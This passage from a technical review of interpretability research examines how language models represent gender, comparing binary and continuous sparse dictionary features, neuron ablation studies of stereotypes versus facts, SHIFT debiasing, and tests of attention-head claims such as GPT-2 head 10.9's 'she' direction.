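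Binary dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than continuous ones, and inserting them into the model raised its prediction error more. To measure interpretability, Quirke and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to describe a feature from 40 example texts, then use the description to distinguish 50 texts that activate the feature from 50 random ones. In one version of this test, binary features in SmolLM2-135M scored at least as well as continuous ones in every layer and at every $k$.

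The binary features' advantage disappeared when each feature was weighted by how often it is active. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. The very frequent binary features were mostly uninterpretable. In an invented example, nine binary features score 0.9 and are each active on 1% of tokens, and a tenth scores 0.3 and is active on 50%. Their plain average is 0.84, but their weighted average is 0.39. Ten continuous features that score 0.75 and are each active on 1% of tokens average 0.75 either way.

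The exception was the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, where binary features still scored higher after weighting, at 0.80 against 0.66 on the same version of the test. That comparison comes from a single training run.

### Where the strength goes

Quirke and colleagues suggest that the binary dictionary moves the information that weak activations used to hold into the very frequent features. They conclude that uninterpretable information may be impossible to remove from neural activations, because it reappears elsewhere when it is blocked in one place. Their evidence is indirect. They showed that the frequent features appear and are hard to interpret, but did not trace any information from a weak activation to one of them.

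A dictionary with on-off activations can represent strength by the number of active features, just as several on-off heads can together produce a graded output. For example, such a dictionary could have two "she" features that each add 0.4 along the gender direction. If one is on for "Robin" and both are on for "Mary", the reconstructions have values of 0.4 and 0.8 along that direction.

Another test, sparse probing, measures how well a classifier can recognize a concept from only a few dictionary features. The scores below are for SmolLM2-135M. For the fine-tuned versions, Quirke and colleagues trained the dictionaries further to preserve the model's predictions.

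| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

According to the paper's text, binary dictionaries did worse than continuous ones until fine-tuning, but its figures show this only in layer 0. In the other three layers, the binary dictionaries did better from the start. On-off features are therefore often enough to recognize a category, which is presence-coding in the terms introduced earlier. The test doesn't measure degree, so a similar result for gender would leave open whether activation strength also matters.

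Quirke and colleagues don't recommend binary dictionaries for most purposes. They suggest mixing on-off and continuous features, since each kind suits some concepts better. Whether a gender feature is on-off or continuous could then be learned in training.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also forced activations to 0 or 1, but report no very frequent features and more interpretable features than any dictionary they compared with theirs. They penalized how often each feature is active across a batch of 512 vectors, instead of fixing the number of active features per word. A feature active on a fraction $x$ of the batch adds $-x \log_2 x$ to the penalty, which is 0.07 at 1% and 0.5 at 50%. A further penalty discourages features from being active together.

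This suggests that the very frequent features come partly from the training method, not only from removing strength. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that rounding still discards information, and they propose combining several on-off features into one number with more than two values. This deliberately builds in the arrangement seen in the two "she" features above. The two studies used different models, training objectives and interpretability tests, so their scores aren't comparable.

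### A score for differences in strength

Counting which concepts activate a unit ignores how strongly they do so. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, proposed a score that compares the full distributions of activations. For $k$ concepts with activation distributions $P_1, \dots, P_k$ and an average distribution $M$, the score is

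$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(P_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, in bits. This is the Jensen-Shannon distance, scaled to run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Suppose a "she" feature is active on every clearly feminine name and on every ambiguous name. On feminine names its activation is 0.8 in 90% of sentences and 0.4 in the rest. On ambiguous names the proportions are reversed. The average of the two distributions is split evenly between 0.8 and 0.4, so its entropy is 1 bit, while each distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The score is $\sqrt{0.53} = 0.73$, so activation strength separates the two kinds of name well. If a researcher replaced every positive activation with 1, the two distributions would be identical and the score would be 0.

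For 14 categories of encyclopedia article, the average score on Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.41 for the model's own units to 0.68 for a dictionary with about 65,000 features. Scores also rose on the other four datasets, which covered parts of speech, named entities, news topics and emotions. Some of the rise may come from a rule that gives a score of 1 to any unit active for only one concept, since sparse features are more likely to meet this condition.

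Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether activation strength helps to remove a concept. Their method estimates the probability that an activation came from the target concept and reduces the activation by that proportion. To remove "clearly feminine" from the invented feature, it would cut an activation of 0.8 by 90%, to 0.08, and one of 0.4 by 10%, to 0.36. Dictionary features gave better results than the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons with this method, but in only 19 when units were switched off completely. Different strengths of one feature can therefore stand for different things, at least for those concepts.

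For gender, the score depends on which groups a researcher compares. The activations of 10.9 SV0 on "he" and "she" prompts are so far apart that the score would be close to 1 whether the code is graded or discrete. Comparing names that are 95% and 70% female would be more informative. A score near 0 would mean that the activation doesn't distinguish them. A high score would mean that it does, but not that the model uses the difference.

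### Binarizing gender features in attention heads

No published study appears to have forced gender features in attention outputs to be on or off. Quirke and colleagues worked mainly on MLPs, and Cho and colleagues on whole hidden states. The dictionaries that Kissane and colleagues trained would make the experiment possible in GPT-2 small without training anything new. For a set $G$ of gender features, a researcher could replace the layer's vector $z$ with

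$$z' = z + \sum_{i \in G} \left(m_i\,[f_i > 0] - f_i\right) d_i$$

where $m_i$ is the feature's average activation when it is on, and the bracket equals 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. Everything else in $z$ stays as it was, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so the errors of the late-layer dictionaries would not distort the result. The researcher could then check whether the logit differences for names of varying femininity move closer together.

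The experiment could underestimate how graded the representation of gender is, because some weakly gendered names will have an activation of exactly zero. The researcher would also need to record $w_i \cdot z + c_i$, the value before ReLU, to find out whether the dictionary's threshold has removed a weak signal.

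## Tests of explanations that name a gender feature

A researcher who finds a direction that raises the score of "she" may report that the head contains a "she feature". This means that the activation is high when the text is about a woman, and that high activation makes the model more likely to write "she". It also suggests that the activation responds to gender itself, rather than to something that usually accompanies it, and that the feature works the same way in other sentences. Researchers test these last two points less often. The experiments below tested them, but in models larger than GPT-2 small or on tasks other than choosing a pronoun.

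### Facts and stereotypes in the same neurons

The word "woman" is feminine by definition, while "nurse" is feminine only by stereotype. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates the two. "The woman is nice, isn't" tests factual gender, and "The nurse is nice, isn't" tests a stereotype. Other prompts have gender words, names, gendered nouns such as "sister" or stereotyped terms such as "nurse" as their expected answers. A prompt counts as stereotypical if its subject or its expected answer depends on a stereotype.

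Veloso and Schütze count names as factual, although they acknowledge that guessing a person's gender from a name can be wrong. Their twenty names come from the 2023 pronoun study and include "Mary", "Susan", "John" and "Gary" but no ambiguous name.

Llama-3.1-8B gives the expected pronoun a probability of 79% for the feminine names and 77% for the masculine ones in this set. The masculine default appears where the cue is weak, as with stereotyped subjects. The probability of "he" is 55% for masculine stereotypes, but the probability of "she" is only 15% for feminine ones.

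To find each circuit, the researchers estimated how much each connection between components affects the answer, then kept the smallest set that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. In Llama, the pronoun circuits for names and for stereotypes share 40% of their combined connections, compared with 57% for names and gendered nouns. The stereotype circuit recovers 97% of the performance on names, about as much as the names' own circuit (96%). The names' circuit recovers 71% of the performance on stereotypes.

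Of the 100 MLP neurons that matter most for choosing a pronoun from a gendered noun, 70 are also among the top 100 for choosing one from a stereotype. In Olmo-7B, the other model in the study, the number is 84. One Olmo neuron that raises "her" and "she" and lowers "he" and "his" is important for both names and stereotypes.

A neuron can raise or lower gendered words without representing gender. The study calls a neuron interpretable if at least one gendered term is among the ten words it raises or lowers most. One Llama neuron that meets this standard raises "him" and lowers "he", so it seems to distinguish grammatical objects from subjects.

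### What ablation removed

Veloso and Schütze then zeroed the 50 neurons that mattered most for predicting gender from stereotypes, as someone trying to remove bias might. They measured the effect on GKnow and two older benchmarks. StereoSet offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated completion for each sentence. DiFair compares the probabilities of masculine and feminine words in sentences with and without gender cues.

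| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Olmo before | Olmo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKnow, stereotypical: probability of the expected answer | 67.7% | 47.0% | 63.7% | 56.3% |
| GKnow, factual: probability of the expected answer | 91.5% | 79.9% | 90.1% | 82.8% |
| StereoSet: probability of the stereotyped completion | 65.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% | 61.4% |
| DiFair, no gender cue: gap between genders | 6.5 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
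| DiFair, gender cue: gap between genders | 45.6 | 15.3 | 48.3 | 26.7 |

The ablation modestly reduces stereotyping on StereoSet, where stereotyped completions lose probability and anti-stereotyped ones gain it, but it also causes some factual loss. StereoSet misses this loss because it doesn't test whether the model still uses "she" for a woman. On GKnow's factual prompts, Llama preferred the expected answer every time before the ablation and 90% of the time afterwards. The loss also shows up on DiFair, which includes sentences where a gap between the genders is correct. In Llama, the ablation cut the gap by about two thirds both where it was unwanted and where it was needed.

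The loss is clearer in log-odds, though these figures are rough because they are calculated from average probabilities. In Llama, the log-odds of the expected answer over the opposite gender fell by 0.17 on stereotypical prompts and by 0.68 on factual ones. In Olmo, they fell by 0.28 and 0.61. Removing neurons chosen for their role in stereotypes therefore weakened the preference for the expected answer more on factual prompts than on stereotypical ones.

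Some of the damage was unrelated to gender. On Llama's stereotypical prompts, the probability of a neutral third answer rose from 3% to 29%, while the probability of the opposite-gender answer fell. In a separate test on Olmo, ablating five neurons cut the number of personal pronouns among the model's ten most likely next words from 308 to 130 across the prompts, and verbs replaced many of them.

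Ablating random neurons changed almost nothing. Ablating only the neurons that were important for stereotypes but not for facts flipped none of Llama's answers and slightly raised the probability of the stereotyped answer. The neurons that strongly influenced the answers were important for both stereotypes and facts.

### Why a mixed activation has no single scale

Suppose that a direction responds both to stated gender and to stereotype:

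$$\alpha = 0.8\,F + 0.4\,S$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the text says that the person is a woman, −1 if it says that the person is a man, and 0 if it doesn't say. $S$ runs from −1 for a strongly masculine stereotype to 1 for a strongly feminine one. The weights are invented.

A nurse of unstated gender gives $\alpha = 0.4$, and so does a mechanic whom the text describes as a woman, since $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. The first value comes entirely from a stereotype, and the second from a stated gender partly offset by a stereotype. A researcher who sees 0.4 can't tell these cases apart, so $\alpha$ measures neither how feminine the stereotype is nor how clearly the text states the gender.

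$\alpha$ can still be read as the total push towards "she". This reading is reasonable for a name and an occupation, which are both uncertain evidence about the same person. But a stated fact about the person's gender should settle the question, and in this formula a stereotype can still pull $\alpha$ halfway back to zero. Scaling $\alpha$ down to reduce bias also reduces the effect of the stated fact in the same proportion.

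A second direction with different weights would give two equations for the two unknowns. This works poorly if the two directions are almost parallel, as Dunefsky and Cohan found for the pronoun and occupation vectors in GPT-Neo-1.3B.

### Removing gender features from a classifier

Sparse dictionary features are a finer unit than neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can identify the gender features among them by inspecting them. They turned Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B into classifiers that read a biography and decide whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

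Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the dictionary features that most affect the classifier's decisions. There were 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, using the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant. Some, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
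3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If needed, retrain the classifier's final layer on the same biased data.

In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession that the classifier classifies least accurately.

| Version | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
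|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Judged features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
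| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

After retraining, the classifiers did almost as well as ones trained on balanced data, although their own training data included no male nurses or female professors. The neuron version failed even though the researchers used balanced data to choose the neurons. The neurons that mattered most for gender were also useful for identifying the profession, much as the neurons in GKnow contributed to both facts and stereotypes.

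SHIFT keeps or discards each feature. Its success is good evidence that these yes-or-no judgements are enough to remove a signal, but weak evidence that the features themselves are on or off. Setting a feature to zero removes both its presence and its strength, so the result would be the same whether the feature was graded or discrete. The features that SHIFT kept still had continuous activations. A researcher could distinguish the two possibilities by binarizing the original classifier's gender features, as in the experiment outlined earlier for attention heads.

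The task also makes the judgement easier, because gender is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse and a judge can discard features for both stated gender and stereotypes. Marks and colleagues didn't need to separate the two, and they didn't test whether the altered models could still complete a sentence about Mary with "she". They note that labels may vary between annotators and between tasks.

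### Four tests of a head's role

A claim about a head's role also needs to hold when the sentence changes. Philip Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this for attention heads in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. (This is not the Quirke who worked on binary dictionaries.) The tasks were arithmetic, number comparison, digit properties, dates and clock times, with factual recall as a control. None involved gender.

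| Criterion | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the heads' outputs to zero and check whether one task suffers more than the others | Five-head sets passed in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier to identify the task from the heads' activations | 76% to 93% accuracy |
| Reversibility | After the ablation, restore the heads' own activations at the positions of the prompt | Repaired 82% to 104% of the damage in eight heads or sets of heads |
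| Transfer | Move the activations into a prompt that asks for a different computation | None of those eight transferred the computation cleanly |

One head in the first layer of Qwen passes the first three tests and fails the last. It belongs to a set whose removal damages clock-time problems far more than other tasks, and restoring its activations on the prompt repairs 82% of its own damage. Quirke then moved its activations from a problem about adding hours into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the answer to the addition by 1.21, but activations from a prompt that asked for the same computation in different words raised it by 1.34. The head was therefore carrying something general about the source prompt, and the patch didn't transfer addition.

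A smooth dose-response curve can mislead in the same way. In another Qwen head, a few singular directions seemed to encode choosing an item from an ordered list. Adding their signal at strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 raised the log-probability of the intended answer almost proportionally, by 0.07, 0.13 and 0.22. But it changed no answers on the prompts where the model was least certain, and the log-probability moved about as much on control prompts with the same answer. A graded response shows that the model's output depends on the size of a push along a direction, not that the direction encodes what its label says.

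Some heads may still carry a portable computation despite these failures. Quirke ran the full transfer test in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation task, with 25 prompts per task. To check the method, Quirke took a vector known to encode a task and added it to prompts that didn't specify one, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite, so the method may miss signals that conflict with the text of the prompt.

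For head 10.9 of GPT-2 small, the evidence is strongest on decodability, since the head's activations separate "he" prompts from "she" prompts. The 2023 circuit search and the learned masks support necessity. No one appears to have removed the gender direction and then restored it. The swap experiments come closest to testing transfer, but Ahmad and colleagues moved only class averages between sentences built on one template. They report no controls that swap "Mary" for "Susan" or shift the activations equally far in a random direction.

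### Rewriting the claim about head 10.9

A more careful version of "head 10.9 has a she feature" would be:

In GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't", head 10.9 writes along a direction (SV0 of its OV matrix) that raises the scores of "her", "she" and "herself". The head's activation along this direction is typically between 0.56 and 0.75 when the expected pronoun is "she", and between −0.38 and −0.17 when it is "he". Changing the activations along the head's two feminine directions, SV0 and SV1, from their "she" averages to their "he" averages lowers the score of "she" relative to "he" by about 1.7 logits through the direct path to the output, roughly a third of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. The tests did not cover ambiguous names, neutral subjects, occupations, stated pronouns, other sentence types, or whether differences within either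 range affect the pronoun.

The ranges are the published means plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. They leave a gap from −0.17 to 0.56, where the claim makes no prediction. If "Robin" gave an activation of 0.2, a reader could not interpret that value from the short label, but could see from the longer claim that the head has values outside both ranges.

The effect size is for SV0 and SV1 together because Ahmad and colleagues didn't report a swap of SV0 alone. If a unit of output has the same effect along either direction, SV0 accounts for about 1.0 of the 1.7 logits. The 1.7 excludes the unexplained offset of 0.9, which reduces the published drop at natural strength to 0.8.

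Flip rates would give a very different impression of the effect's size. Swapping only the feminine directions changed 2.8% of the model's correct "she" choices to "he" at natural strength, 12.3% at twice that strength and 99.1% at five times. Quoting only the last figure would be misleading, because it comes from activations that GPT-2 small doesn't produce on these prompts.

The longer version also drops the word "has". That word suggests that the feature is present on "she" prompts and absent on "he" prompts, which is inconsistent with the negative activations on "he" prompts and with the "his" feature that a sparse dictionary links to the same head.

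### When a category is enough

The long version is arguably pedantic. On these prompts, any cut-off between −0.17 and 0.56 sorts the names by gender almost perfectly, and the spread within each group seems to have little effect on the pronoun. The labels "feminine" and "masculine" therefore summarize the activation with very little loss, and they are easy to remember.

Research on neurons supports this reply. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded activations for categories such as world news, sports and business. In the neurons most associated with a category, each category's activations tended to form a bell-shaped cluster with limited overlap with the others. They therefore assigned each label to a range of activations, again the mean plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, instead of to the whole neuron. In a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to sort encyclopedia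 articles, zeroing activations only within the target category's range cut accuracy on that category by 78 points and on the others by 1.5. Zeroing the same neurons entirely cut accuracy by 81 and 15 points.

The method worked less well where clusters overlapped. On the same data in Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers had not fine-tuned, erasing one category's ranges still lowered the other categories' scores by 66 points. In GPT-2, the clusters overlapped heavily in early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

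A label loses more information the closer together the clusters are. For two bell-shaped clusters of equal size and spread, a cut-off at the midpoint misclassifies 2% of inputs if the means are four standard deviations apart, 16% if they are two apart and 31% if they are one apart. The means for 10.9 SV0 are about 23 apart on clear-cut names. If ambiguous names fell in the gap between the clusters, the label would fail on the inputs that distinguish a graded code from a discrete one.

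Even when clusters are well separated, an activation beyond a cluster may not mean more of the same thing. Haider and colleagues describe a Llama neuron whose typical activations for science and technology news came from stories about microprocessors. Articles near the top of that range mixed in business topics such as subscription plans, and articles near the bottom mixed in world news and sports, so a larger activation doesn't mean that a story is more scientific. Similarly, a value well above 0.75 on a gender direction might come from a very feminine name or from something that wasn't in the tag-question prompts.
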